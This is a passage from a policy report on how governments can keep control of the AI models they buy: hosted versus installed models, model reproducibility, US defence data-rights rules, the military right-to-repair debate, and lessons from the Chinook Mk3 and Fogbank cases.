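The hosted and downloadable versions of a model can also differ. Qwen sells access to Qwen3.8-Max, a hosted model based on the downloadable Qwen3.8. It adds image input, built-in tools and a higher default limit on how much text the model can handle at once. The downloadable version accepts only text, so an agency that used the hosted one to read scanned forms could not simply switch to its own copy if the service ended.

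Developers withdraw old versions because keeping each one available occupies chips. An agency using a hosted model must then rewrite its instructions for the new version, repeat its tests and perhaps seek a new security approval, on the developer's timetable. Staff who had learnt where the old model tended to go wrong have to start again. An agency with an installed model can choose when to switch, but the longer it keeps the old model, the longer attackers have to study its weaknesses.

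Silent updates are harder to deal with because the customer may not know that anything has changed. A developer can change a model, a filter or the system prompt without changing the product's name. Choi and colleagues cite earlier research in which updated models failed on inputs that the previous version had handled correctly. The average score may hide this. If two versions each get 90 out of 100 questions right but fail on different questions, the new version gives wrong answers to ten questions that the old one answered correctly. To notice this, an agency has to save the model's answer to each question. Some purchase contracts require notice of changes, but no document from the developer can replace those saved answers.

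If the developer goes bankrupt, a hosted service lasts until someone stops paying for the servers. If the developer refuses to keep supplying the government, it can close the account the same day. Documentation cannot restore the service, because the agency has no copy of the model to run. An installed model keeps working in both cases, unless the software has to check a licence over the internet or the licence expires. However, it slowly becomes less useful as its information goes out of date and nobody fixes the filters. Escrow, in which a third party holds the weights and code until agreed conditions occur, covers some of these cases. An agency that cannot tolerate an outage should have either the weights or a tested second supplier in advance.

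### Evidence from attempts to rebuild models

Researchers can test whether even a full set of documents is enough to maintain a model, because some developers publish nearly everything. *Puro-2B* (2026) distinguishes open-weight releases, which let people download a model, from open-recipe releases, which also provide the code, the settings, intermediate versions, and the data or a way to reconstruct it. Its examples of open-recipe projects include OLMo, Pythia and SmolLM3.

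Material of that quality is enough to rebuild a model, at least a small one. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026), a team retrained its own model of 1.2 billion weights on a different type of chip, using the same code, tokenizer and data order. The average test scores of the two runs agreed to within 0.0001. Repeating your own work is easier than repeating someone else's, but outsiders can also use such a release. For *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), an outside group trained its own variant of a one-billion-weight OLMo model.

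Even small gaps in the record can make a model or experiment hard to reproduce. After one of the Olmo 3 models was trained, the word "[REMOVED]" replaced some redacted documents in the dataset for reproducing it. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) says this prevents an exact reproduction. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports experiments on a dataset that Nvidia gives out only after manual approval. The documents that each run received also depended on the order of the files and on how many processors shared the work. An outsider would need both the data and a record of the order, so the researchers repeated their comparisons on an open dataset.

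Skilled teams can get similar performance with much less than full documentation. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 without full details of how it was made. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, reports that within months several groups had reached comparable performance with similar methods and open data. Amazon's team started from the public base weights of the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air and rebuilt only the post-training, using public data and paying for no new human ratings. Chang and colleagues report that the result beat Z.ai's own finished version on every benchmark they compared except one for creative writing. The first stage of this post-training alone used 512 H200 chips.

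This is encouraging for a government, but none of those benchmarks measures whether the model refuses dangerous requests. A ministry that rebuilt its model this way might get one that codes better but refuses such requests less reliably, and it would find out only if it tested for both. Two versions with similar scores can also behave differently on a particular case, which matters if officials have approved one version for decisions about people.

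AI agents may soon do much of the labour. In *RECLAIM*, the agents received each paper and whatever its authors had released:

| What the authors released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 41% |
| Code and data, no weights | 27% |
| Data, no code | 15% |

With only about 33 papers in each group, the drop from 41% to 27% could be chance. For the strongest agent overall, the drop from 41% with everything to 12% without code was too large to be chance. Failed attempts used on average 29% of the computing time available, so money and chips were not the obstacle. The most common mistake was to rewrite a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. For seven papers, a released settings file or model card contradicted the paper. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human attempts for comparison, so they cannot tell how many of the near misses were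 due to the agents rather than ordinary variation between runs.

These rates probably understate what agents can do now, because the test left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost. On *PaperBench*, in which agents rebuild research from 20 papers without the original code, Qwen reported scores in August 2026 of 93.0 for its own Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8 for Claude Fable 5. These scores come from a shorter version of *PaperBench* that grades the code an agent writes without checking whether it reproduces the results. They are therefore not comparable with the 21.0% that the best agent in the original *PaperBench* study scored on the full version in 2025. Still, writing the missing code is clearly becoming the easier part of the work. The missing data is harder to replace, because an agent cannot work out from a paper which documents a developer bought or what its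 paid raters preferred.

### The "substantially equivalent" standard

If a government cannot reasonably require an exact copy, it needs a lower standard that is still useful. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, wrote one for AI in 2024. To meet it, a developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for "a skilled person" to build "a substantially equivalent system".

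*The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires a developer to describe all its training data, including data it cannot share, but not to hand the data over. The description must cover where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list any training data that is public or for sale, and say where to get it. The Open Source Initiative explains that training data is not equivalent to source code, because people who modify a trained model don't necessarily work from the data. That is right about fine-tuning but less convincing for retraining, where a description of data such as private conversations is a poor substitute for the data itself.

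The definition also gives no test of equivalence. Under the defence standard, the new item has to duplicate the physical, interface and functional characteristics of the old one, which an inspector can measure. Two language models might answer tax questions equally well but differ greatly in how well they resist attacks. A government that borrows the definition's wording would have to add its own tests and pass marks. With these additions, the definition makes a good checklist for a package that lets others rebuild a model. It requires considerably more than most developers of "open" models provide.

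### Knowledge that documents leave out

A developer's staff know some things that they never write down. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) calls this tacit knowledge: skill that people have not put fully into words, and perhaps cannot, such as how to ride a bicycle. It passes from person to person through practice. If a generation of specialists retires without successors, the knowledge can disappear even if every report is still in the archive.

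The main historical case in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* is the laboratory at Los Alamos. By April 1943 physicists understood the principle of an atomic bomb well enough to teach it to new recruits in five lectures. The first plan for the laboratory was for about 40 people. Less than three years later it had around 3,000 technical staff. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but jobs that had looked simple also turned out to be hard. For example, the physicists had assumed the military could supply a suitable gun to fire one piece of uranium into another, but they had to design most of it themselves. The Soviet and British programmes later set out to copy an American design and ended up reinventing much of it. Decades later, American weapons makers had similar trouble reproducing Fogbank, a material they had once made themselves.

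Training a large model requires judgement, such as deciding whether a sudden jump in the error rate will pass or means the run is ruined. Chang and colleagues say that some of their conclusions come from experience rather than controlled experiments, and that published accounts of training usually leave out the engineering details that made it work. Their own account is unusually open, but it reports only the choices that mattered in practice.

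The comparison with bombs has limits. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that later programmes benefit from knowing how hard the task is, that useful skills can come from neighbouring industries, and that someone might find a simpler route. All three points apply more strongly to AI. Engineers often move between companies, and the R1 replications took months. Software also preserves more than a machinist's notes do, since a saved program will run exactly as before on the right machine. A country with a healthy AI industry is therefore unlikely to lose the general ability to build models, but an agency can easily lose the knowledge of how its own system works, especially if the developer's staff have done all the maintenance.

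Agency staff can find gaps in the package by practising maintenance while the developer is still available to help. They can restore the model from the files they hold, move it to a different machine and fine-tune it on a small task. Any answer they need from the developer is something the package should contain.

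## How defence contracts secure technical data

A government has to obtain both the technical files it needs and permission to use them. The US Department of Defense, which has bought drawings, manuals and software from contractors for decades, handles the two in separate parts of a contract. The data rights are a licence that sets out how the government may use and share the contractor's material. A list in the contract specifies what material the contractor must deliver.

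The rules are under revision. Since 1 February 2026, contracting officers have used the text in the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*, which covers technical data and software in one standard clause instead of two. A formal rulemaking with public comment will follow, according to *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. The interim text has some inconsistencies. For example, its standard label for restricted software cites a clause that the document itself removes.

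### Who paid decides most of the rights

The contractor keeps ownership and gives the government a licence. Its breadth depends mainly on whose money paid for the development.

| Rights | Who paid for development | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Government only | Use, change and share the material for any purpose |
| Government purpose | Both | Anything within government; share it outside for government work, including competitions for new contracts, but not for commercial use. Normally becomes unlimited after five years |
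| Limited (technical data) | Contractor only | Use and copy it within government; share it outside only in a few cases, such as emergency repairs |
| Restricted (software) | Contractor only | Run it on one computer at a time, back it up and modify it; let hired contractors fix faults under a confidentiality agreement |
| Specifically negotiated | Either or both | Whatever the two sides agree, but never less than limited or restricted rights |

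Officials determine who funded development at the lowest practicable level, so the government can hold different rights in different parts of one vehicle. If a company designed an engine at its own expense and the army paid to develop a new fuel pump, the government has unlimited rights in the pump's drawings but generally only limited rights in the engine's.

The government gets unlimited rights to some material no matter who paid. This includes "form, fit, and function" data, which describe an item's dimensions and performance well enough for a buyer to identify a replacement that fits. It also includes manuals for custom software, the results of tests the contract required as part of the work, and most data needed for maintenance.

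Special licences can set different terms for different parts of the data. GAO describes one that the F/A-18 fighter programme negotiated when it bought its last aircraft. The government may share some of the data freely. When work that uses other data involves a new part or a critical safety item, the government must offer the work to the manufacturer first, and may bring in another company if the manufacturer declines. Only a few officials may see the remaining 20 specifications, and only when they need to. An AI developer might accept similar terms, such as a first right to retrain its own model, more readily than unrestricted sharing.

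### From the contract's list to accepted data

A right to use data doesn't help the government if the contract doesn't require the company to deliver the data. If the army pays for the whole development of a radio, it has unlimited rights in the drawings, but the company has no duty to hand them over unless the contract lists them. Two contractors' lawyers, Evans and Conroy (2024), advised AI companies in *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights* to look for contract terms that might require them to deliver datasets. They wrote that by changing those terms, a company may be able to keep a dataset from the government even if the government has a theoretical right to use it.

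Delivery works as follows:

1. Before the award, each bidder lists the data and software that it wants to deliver with restrictions, and gives its reasons. A bidder that omits the list and does not correct the omission cannot win.
2. The contract sets out the data to be delivered, the schedule and the standard they must meet. Defence buyers call this a contract data requirements list. Where practicable, each item has its own price.
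3. The contractor delivers the data and labels whatever it wants to restrict. Officials presume that they have unlimited rights in anything without a label. A contractor that forgot one has six months to ask to add it, and cannot hold the government liable for sharing the material in the meantime.
4. Officials inspect the delivery. They can reject technical data that do not meet the contract and withhold up to 10% of the contract price until the contractor puts them right.
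5. Officials also review the labels. The contractor has 60 days to correct a label with the wrong wording. If officials doubt the restriction itself, they can ask for evidence and then issue a formal challenge.

Challenging a contractor's restriction on technical data can be slow. The contracting officer needs reasonable grounds, and a need for broader rights is not enough. The contractor has 60 days to reply. If the officer then rules against the restriction, the government normally still has to respect it until any appeal is over. For commercial products, officials must presume that the company paid for all the development, and they cannot begin a challenge without evidence that it did not.

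The volume of paperwork makes it harder to secure technical data. GAO reports that one contract for a new weapon on the Stryker, an armoured vehicle, produced at least 1,274 items of technical data. F/A-18 officials, who check a sample of each delivery, told GAO that they rejected 80% of deliveries because of improper labels.

### Maintenance data and the manufacturing exception

By law the Pentagon has unlimited rights to technical data needed for operation, maintenance, installation and training, even if the contractor paid for development. The exception is "detailed manufacturing or process data", which describe the steps, sequences and conditions a manufacturer uses to make an item or perform a process.

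Some data concern both maintenance and manufacturing. Instructions for replacing a pump are plainly maintenance data. The temperature at which the manufacturer hardened the pump's shaft is manufacturing data, but a depot that rebuilds worn shafts needs it too. The Pentagon's intellectual property specialists told GAO that such overlap is not uncommon and leads to disputes over what the government can demand. Evans and Conroy say that the Pentagon has historically taken an extremely broad view of what maintenance requires. In September 2025 GAO asked Congress to clarify how both sides should treat data that are necessary for maintenance and also describe manufacturing. The February 2026 rules keep the exception.

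The maintenance right is also limited to technical data, which the current standard clause defines to include software manuals but not software. This limit matters more for AI than for pumps. A contractor that wrote a program at its own expense has to let the government share the operating instructions, but not the source code. Restricted rights allow the government to hire someone to fix the program, but that person can work only with the files the government ordered under the contract.

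### Options, late orders and competition

When officials sign a contract, they rarely know what data they will need in fifteen years. They could ask for everything, but GAO warns that asking for more than they need can raise the price or discourage companies from bidding.

A priced option sets the price of the data and lets the government decide later whether to buy them. Federal law requires the Pentagon, as far as practicable, to negotiate a price for data before it selects a company to develop, produce or sustain a major weapon, while bidders are still competing. Many options have a time limit, so the government has to keep track of the deadline.

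Deferred ordering lets officials order data that they did not list in advance. If the contract includes a deferred ordering clause, they can request anything "generated" (first created) in performing the contract until three years after they accept the last item of equipment or the contract ends, whichever is later. An agency could therefore order the logs from a fine-tuning job it had paid for, but not the training records of a base model that the developer had finished a year earlier.

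The Pentagon can also consider data rights when choosing a winning bidder. It cannot require bidders to give up more than the standard rights in privately funded work, but it can consider how their restrictions would affect the government. When the army bought a 30-millimetre turret upgrade for the Stryker, it gave better ratings to bidders that offered broader rights. It obtained complete data for the weapon and for fitting it to the vehicle, but still depends on the original manufacturer for the vehicle itself. An agency choosing among several similar AI models could use the same method, but it would have much less bargaining power once it had built its work around one of them.

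### A private model fine-tuned with defence money

Suppose a developer trains a model with its own money and licenses it to the public. The army then pays the developer to fine-tune a copy on vehicle repair records. The rights the government can claim depend first on whether the army's copy is still commercial software.

A commercial AI model fine-tuned for the army would probably still count as commercial software. Under the Department of Defense rules, commercial software stays commercial after a minor modification, which includes any change of a type customarily available on the market, and developers sell fine-tuning to ordinary businesses. The government would then have only the rights in the developer's usual licence, plus any it negotiated. Officials could not insist on technical information that the developer does not normally give the public, unless it documents changes made at the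 government's expense. The army could therefore require a record of the fine-tuning it paid for, but not of the original training.

If the work changed the model so much that it no longer counted as commercial, the standard clause would apply, and lawyers would have to decide how to classify the weights. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) warns that the categories of software and technical data fit weights badly, and sometimes not at all. Weights are only numbers, not a set of instructions like a computer program. But the definition of software also covers formulae and "related material" that would let someone recreate the software, which could include weights. A file of weights also matches the definition of a database, a collection of data in a form a computer can process. Databases are not software, and Evans and Conroy explain that they can count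 as technical data.

The government's rights in model weights depend on whether the weights count as software or technical data. If privately funded weights are software, the government has restricted rights and may run them on only one computer at a time unless the contract allows more. That limit would be unworkable for a model as large as Qwen3.8, which needs several servers. If the weights are technical data, the government could argue that it has unlimited rights in them, because nobody can operate a model without its weights. A developer that had spent heavily on training would contest that. Treating weights as software seems more natural, since they determine what the program does, but a careful buyer would define them in the contract and state how many machines may run them.

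Fine-tuned weights also make it hard to establish who paid for what. Officials can trace the funding of ordinary software down to a single subroutine. Full fine-tuning can change numbers throughout the network, so nobody can identify the part that the army paid for. The government could argue that the whole fine-tuned model had mixed funding, which would give the government "government purpose rights". It could then hire a rival company to maintain the model for the army, though the rival could not sell the model. National Law Review describes a bolder argument that, even if the base model was entirely commercial, the fine-tuned weights were developed under the contract because the government paid for the fine-tuning. It finds no clear answer in the regulations.

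Evans and Conroy point out that the contractor generally has to prove private funding, and may have no record of which parts of a network changed. Better record-keeping would solve some of this. A developer that saves the weights before and after fine-tuning can subtract one set from the other to show what changed. It can also train a small add-on file, called an adapter, and leave the base weights unchanged. The government would then have a strong claim to the adapter but a weak one to the base model. Because the adapter doesn't work without the base model, an agency that pays for an adapter should also secure the use of the base model for as long as it expects to need both.

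The table shows the likely position for each kind of material. Most entries for the standard clause are interpretations that a court could reject.

| Material | Under the developer's usual licence | Under the standard clause |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | What the licence allows | Restricted rights, if weights are software |
| Fine-tuned weights | What the licence allows | Government purpose rights, or possibly unlimited rights |
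| User manual | What the licence allows | Unlimited rights, if the contract requires delivery |
| Description of the base model's training | Nothing, unless the developer agrees | Probably restricted rights |
| Results of tests that the contract ordered | What the contract provides | Unlimited rights |

Software documentation means manuals and similar items that explain what a program can do or how to use it, so a system card might qualify. A description of the training method probably would not, because the definition of software includes design details, algorithms and processes that would let someone recreate a program, and a training method is more like those than like a manual. How training data would be classified is even less certain. Evans and Conroy suggest that the Pentagon may have no rights to a dataset without scientific or technical content, such as a file of benefit claims and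 their outcomes.

The last entry may be the most useful for verification. If an agency makes a safety test part of the contracted work, it has unlimited rights in the results and could show them to other agencies without the developer's permission.

The Pentagon can avoid the standard categories by using an "other transaction", an agreement outside the ordinary procurement rules. GAO notes that this gives the government more flexibility to negotiate over intellectual property. An agency in a strong bargaining position could obtain the weights, the training records and permission to bring in another company. But an agency that accepted the developer's terms could end up with fewer rights than the minimum in an ordinary contract.

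The *Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act of 2025*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives by Representative Sara Jacobs, would require competition for Pentagon contracts to supply large general-purpose models. Data rights would be among the priorities in those competitions, but the bill does not specify which rights or documents the Pentagon should seek.

### The dispute over a military right to repair

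A company that developed equipment with its own money can currently restrict most of the technical data, and the government has to negotiate for more. Supporters of a military right to repair want to change this default. In 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Tim Sheehy, a Republican, introduced the Warrior Right to Repair Act. The bill would require contractors to give the Pentagon access to the technical data and materials it needs to repair its own equipment, according to Warren's office (2026).

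*Defense right to repair spurs debate over contractors' IP rights* (Robertson, 2026) reports that defence companies warn such provisions could weaken their intellectual property. They argue that a company that spends its own money on a design expects to earn it back through sales and repairs. If the government can pass the design to a cheaper rival, the company has less reason to spend the money or to offer its best technology to the military. They also argue that a company that expects to lose repair work can charge more for the equipment at the start. *Right-to-Repair And Red Tape* (2026), a podcast from Wiley, also raises the question of whether the Pentagon already has the legal tools it needs.

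The investment argument is reasonable for designs that a company paid for entirely and also sells elsewhere. It is weaker for equipment that only the military buys, because the company has no other customer for its best technology. Some scholars also told Robertson that the proposals would protect patents and trade secrets. The Pentagon does have tools for negotiating the price of data, but most of them work only before it signs a contract. After that, it has to ask the one company that can sell the data. GAO cites a Pentagon survey of more than 200 programmes already in service, in which nearly half of respondents said the price quoted for data or rights was not fair and reasonable. These are the buyers' own judgements, but they suggest that bargaining after the purchase often fails.

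The National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group for contractors, has supported a compromise in which the Pentagon would pay each time it used a company's data library, according to techyes' *Military contractors right to repair ndaa data as a service*. That might be cheaper for occasional repairs, but the government would have no copy of its own, as with a hosted AI model.

In 2025, both chambers of Congress passed versions of the reform in their bills for the 2026 defence authorization act, the annual law on defence policy, and the White House supported the reform. The final text left it out, Fox News reported in *Trump-backed military right-to-repair plan stripped from Congress' final defense bill*. Warren and Sheehy accused Congress of siding with contractors over service members.

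The reform returned in the defence policy bills for 2027. In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee adopted an amendment that would give the Pentagon government purpose rights by default, unless the contractor provided evidence that it needed tighter restrictions (Breaking Defense's *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language* (2026)). The Senate Armed Services Committee also wants contractors to justify their restrictions and would let troops repair their own equipment in urgent conditions.

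Either version would help the government with a custom-built model, but perhaps not with the models it is most likely to buy. The Senate committee's default, as quoted by Defense Daily, applies to data and software "delivered" under contracts for non-commercial products. An agency would still have to order the material, and a model sold under a commercial licence would probably fall outside the rule. The default also may not become law. While the two chambers were negotiating the final 2027 text, House committee chair Mike Rogers cast doubt on whether it would include major right-to-repair reforms, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

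## What happened when defence buyers lacked technical data

Defence ministries have kept new helicopters in storage, stripped parts from one submarine to repair another, and struggled to remake a warhead material, all because they lacked technical data. Some lacked the documents, while others lacked the right to use them or the understanding to act on them. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

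### Eight helicopters that Britain could not show to be safe

In 1995 Britain's Ministry of Defence ordered 14 Chinook transport helicopters from Boeing. Eight of them were to be an enhanced version for special forces, the Mk3, with longer range, night vision sensors and better navigation. The ministry budgeted £259 million for the eight and expected the first six by November 1998.

*Battlefield Helicopters* (2004), a report by Britain's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, traces the trouble to the cockpit, where the displays for the weather radar and other new systems did not fit. The Dutch air force had bought Chinooks with a fully digital cockpit, but the ministry did not have the budget for one. It chose a hybrid that no other Chinook had, combining parts of the old analogue cockpit with new digital displays.

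The hybrid cockpit depended on software. A pilot in cloud can rely only on the instruments, so safety officials need good evidence that the software will not show a false altitude. Under British defence standards, specialists would get that evidence by analysing the code and its documentation, but the ministry's contract did not require this analysis. Officials had expected to use evidence about the Dutch system instead, since the British displays were based on the Dutch ones, but this argument failed because the hybrid was a different system.

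The ministry had accepted all eight helicopters by December 2001. They met the contract and in some respects exceeded it. But the ministry could not show that the flight instruments met its own standards, so it allowed the helicopters to fly only above 500 feet, clear of cloud, with pilots steering by what they could see outside. These restrictions allowed only limited trials. The other six Chinooks in the order, which were standard models, flew satisfactorily from the start.

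The contract also left out 45 of the 100 features the ministry had listed as essential. Some of these depended on immature technology that the ministry planned to add later. For most of the 45, officials could find no record of why the ministry had not ordered them, although the auditors thought lack of money had played a significant part.

In 2004 the auditors estimated that bringing the Mk3s broadly up to the standard of the existing fleet would cost another £127 million and take until mid-2007. The ministry instead pursued a project called Fix to Field, which would have made them fit for special operations. It spent five years on negotiations and slow decisions, according to UK Parliament's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009), which summarises the findings of the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines government spending.

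By March 2007 British forces in Afghanistan urgently needed more helicopters. The ministry cancelled Fix to Field and started Reversion, a project to convert the eight helicopters to roughly the standard of its ordinary Chinooks. The National Audit Office found that the ministry decided quickly, without the detailed analysis usual for such a large investment. The committee reported that the ministry also failed to consult Boeing about the likely cost or timetable. The cost estimate later rose by 70%.

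The Ministry of Defence defended its 2007 choice of Reversion as the quickest way to enlarge the fleet, since it would allow more Chinooks in Afghanistan in 2010, two years earlier than otherwise. The auditors accepted the two-year saving but criticised the ministry for abandoning Fix to Field. That project would have cost £85 million more but was "well planned, technically mature, and affordable", as FlightGlobal reported. They concluded that the ministry would not have needed Reversion if it had pursued Fix to Field faster.

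The total cost was about £422 million, or £53 million for each helicopter compared with the £32 million originally budgeted. That excluded the cost of maintaining a stopgap for special operations. Since 2002 the ministry had fitted some older Chinooks with a "Night Enhancement Package" of thermal imagers, moving maps, navigation units and night vision goggles. The package made them harder to fly, and the committee's chairman, Edward Leigh, described it as a key risk to their airworthiness. Keeping the Mk3s in storage avoided one safety risk, but it also meant that troops in Afghanistan had fewer helicopters and made more dangerous journeys by road.

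Leigh blamed the "appalling decision" to buy the aircraft without securing access to the source code. Army Technology reported that Boeing refused to provide access when the ministry later asked for it. Boeing had nevertheless fulfilled its contract, according to the notes to a 2008 National Audit Office press notice, *Ministry of Defence*.

The ministry therefore lacked the code and its documentation, and had not secured a contractual right to demand them. But the 2004 audit suggests that access alone might not have been enough. By then one of the main avionics contractors had offered access to some of the software data. The auditors warned that analysing it would be slow and expensive and might still fail, because the older software did not suit the methods that specialists use to confirm that a design is robust. To be sure of a usable result, the ministry would have had to require, before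 it settled on the cockpit, software that specialists could analyse.

### Five American programmes that depend on their suppliers

Vendor lock is dependence on one supplier because nobody else has the data or rights to do the work. GAO examined it in five American programmes for a September 2025 report. Over 18 months, its staff read contracts and planning documents and interviewed programme managers, maintainers and the Pentagon's intellectual property specialists. They chose equipment already in service for which GAO or others had reported problems with data rights, so the results show how missing data can obstruct repairs but not how often it does. GAO states that the sample does not represent other programmes. Much of the evidence comes from officials, who may be inclined to blame a supplier for delays.

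| Programme | What the government lacks | Effect on maintenance | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| F/A-18 fighter | Data rights for radio-frequency cables, despite trying for over a decade | Only one company can make the part, and repairs generally follow its schedule | Mechanics take cables from grounded aircraft |
| F-35 fighter | Technical data for repairing corrosion | Maintainers need the contractor's help, and it has too few staff available | The programme is buying data in stages |
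| Littoral Combat Ship | Data, special tools and spare parts for systems such as the engines | Repairs wait for the manufacturer | The navy now contracts directly with some component makers |
| Stryker armoured vehicle | Unlimited rights in data for the base vehicle | The army depends on the original manufacturer | It signed a five-year support contract without competition |
| Virginia-class submarine | Data rights for certain components | Manufacturers' schedules can delay repairs | Maintainers take parts from other submarines; the programme plans to stock more spares |

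Taking a part from another aircraft or submarine gets one machine working, but someone has to repair the machine it came from later. GAO warns that doing this too often reduces the number of available aircraft in the long run. F/A-18 officials had considered copying the design from existing cables or buying a stock of spares, but decided that both would cost too much.

Hiring an outside repair company does not necessarily solve the problem. When a hydraulic motor broke in a crane on a Littoral Combat Ship, the navy hired a certified ship-repair company to replace it. The company would not complete the job without the original manufacturer present, and the manufacturer was not available for two and a half weeks. Shipyard officials called that a quick turnaround. They also said that manufacturers take repair jobs in the order they arrive, so the navy cannot put a more urgent ship first.

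The Stryker contract, signed in 2024, is worth about $534 million over five years. Any company would have charged for the work, and GAO does not estimate what a competitor would have charged, so the total does not measure the added cost of vendor lock. Without rival bids, the army cannot easily tell whether it is overpaying, or by how much. For components whose technical data it holds, the army has opened some support services to competition, including training on new equipment.

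The Pentagon's survey of more than 200 programmes, reported to Congress in November 2022, suggests that these five cases are not isolated. Half of the respondents had gaps in data or rights that made it harder to hold competitions or do their own maintenance. Respondents indicated that most of their justifications for buying from a single source were based on inadequate data, software or licence rights. Most had been unable to remove the barriers. However, the survey may overstate the problem, because a manager who wants to avoid a competition has a reason to cite missing data.

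The Pentagon lacked technical data partly because it often used to prefer maintenance by contractors, which required little data of its own. Rising costs and new laws changed its approach after it had bought much of the equipment. Planning was also slow. GAO recommended an intellectual property strategy for the F-35 in 2014, and the programme released one in July 2025. Officials told GAO that once production ends, the remaining options, such as copying or 3D-printing a part, generally work less well than buying the data early.

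In most of these examples, someone knew how to do the repair. The Stryker and F/A-18 programmes mainly lacked rights, while the F-35's maintainers lacked the data for corrosion repairs. F-35 staff also have to use the contractor's computer systems to see the most current data, so they can read the latest version of a document without holding a copy of it. The Littoral Combat Ship also needed specialised tools and spare parts, which a government would have to buy separately even if it held every drawing.

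### A warhead material that proved hard to make again

Fogbank is a classified material in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76, which submarines carry on Trident missiles. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed a new supply of Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reports that the NNSA had kept few records of how workers made the material in the 1980s, that almost all the experts had retired or left, and that the old production plant was gone except for a small pilot facility. No dispute over data rights was involved.

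NNSA recognised the danger and planned to open a new plant in March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process before full production. Meanwhile, staff would practise in the pilot plant and consider a substitute that was easier to make. NNSA did not carry out any part of the plan in full. The schedule was unrealistic, and the programme's manager had no authority to settle a disagreement over safety rules. The new plant opened about a year late. Funding for work at the pilot plant went to other warhead programmes for a time.

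NNSA also dropped the substitute early, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. It had warned against this assumption in its own review of an earlier refurbishment. Better reasons for the decision were that the navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests, and that computer models in 2000 could not show conclusively that a substitute would behave the same way.

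In March 2007 NNSA found problems with the final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million:

| Purpose | Cost |
|---|---|
| Solving the production problems | $22 million |
| Developing a substitute after all | $23 million |
| Keeping the warhead assembly plant ready while it waited | $24 million |

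The first item is the closest measure of what the missing knowledge cost. The total was about 2% of NNSA's 2008 estimate for the W76 programme, although that estimate changed almost every year. The delay did more harm than the expense. While it waited, the navy had to replace ageing parts in its existing warheads, and NNSA set itself a faster production schedule that left less room for further mistakes.

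The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* recounts a 2009 article in which Los Alamos National Laboratory explained the technical problem in its own journal. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records and built a plant that met modern health and safety rules. The new Fogbank was purer than the old, which was a problem because the warhead needed the impurity. Desmond (2016), the editor of a magazine for software developers, adds that the modern cleaning processes had not existed in the 1980s. Engineers had to put specific impurities back in.

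The original makers evidently had no step for adding the impurity because their materials already contained it. A later team could therefore follow the recorded steps with better cleaning methods and get a worse result. This is a form of the tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi described, except that the original workers may not have known that the impurity mattered either.

NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe for Fogbank. In a reply to its critics, reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said the difficulties came from having to build a new production line from scratch, which retirements had made harder. It added that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the original. This is compatible with the Los Alamos account if "recipe" means a list of steps. NNSA had enough of the steps to start again, but did not know which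 features of the old material the warhead depended on.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that GAO had shown bad management but not a lack of government expertise. GAO's timeline partly supports this, because the new plant's delay of about a year matched the programme's delay almost exactly. If engineers had had the full two years to practise, they might have found the impurity before the material was needed. But poor management explains only why relearning the process delayed the warhead, since engineers would have had to relearn it under better managers too.

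Of the three possible gaps, the lack of understanding was decisive here, although the records were also thin. Weapons laboratories have had trouble keeping even ordinary documents. The Energy Department's inspector general found that nuclear sites could not always locate drawings of weapons as their makers had built them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Classified Nuclear Weapon Drawings Missing at Labs*. At Los Alamos, the computer system let people change classified drawings without an approved notice.

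Los Alamos now tries to record what its experts know before they leave, partly through filmed technical interviews (Gibson, 2023, *You can’t download a brain*). Interviews can preserve much that never reached a report, such as why a team rejected a method that seemed better. They are less likely to preserve something like the Fogbank impurity, because an expert would mention it only after noticing that it mattered.

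### How far the comparison with AI holds

The Chinook case resembles AI procurement most closely, because agencies also combine tested parts into untested systems. Suppose an agency buys a model that the developer has evaluated thoroughly, then adds its own system prompt, a search tool and access to its case files. The developer's evidence about the model alone does not establish that this hybrid, like the Mk3's cockpit, is safe, so the agency would have to require tests of its own configuration before it signs the contract.

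Source code would help the agency less than it would have helped the ministry. Inspectors can trace an avionics program's requirements to its code, but a language model's code mostly describes a long series of multiplications, and the model's behaviour depends on its weights. Even with the code, the weights and every training record, an agency might be unable to explain why the model gave a particular answer. It could test the model's behaviour and inspect how the developer trained it, but it could not prove from the design that a certain error would never happen. The Mk3's older software posed a milder form of this problem because it did not suit the available methods of analysis.

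A second difference is that failed verification is harder to notice with AI. The ministry kept the Mk3s in storage because it needed evidence that they were safe before using them. Many office uses of AI face no comparable barrier, so an agency might immediately use an unverified model to process benefit claims. It would avoid the cost of an idle fleet, but mistakes could affect thousands of people before anyone noticed a pattern.

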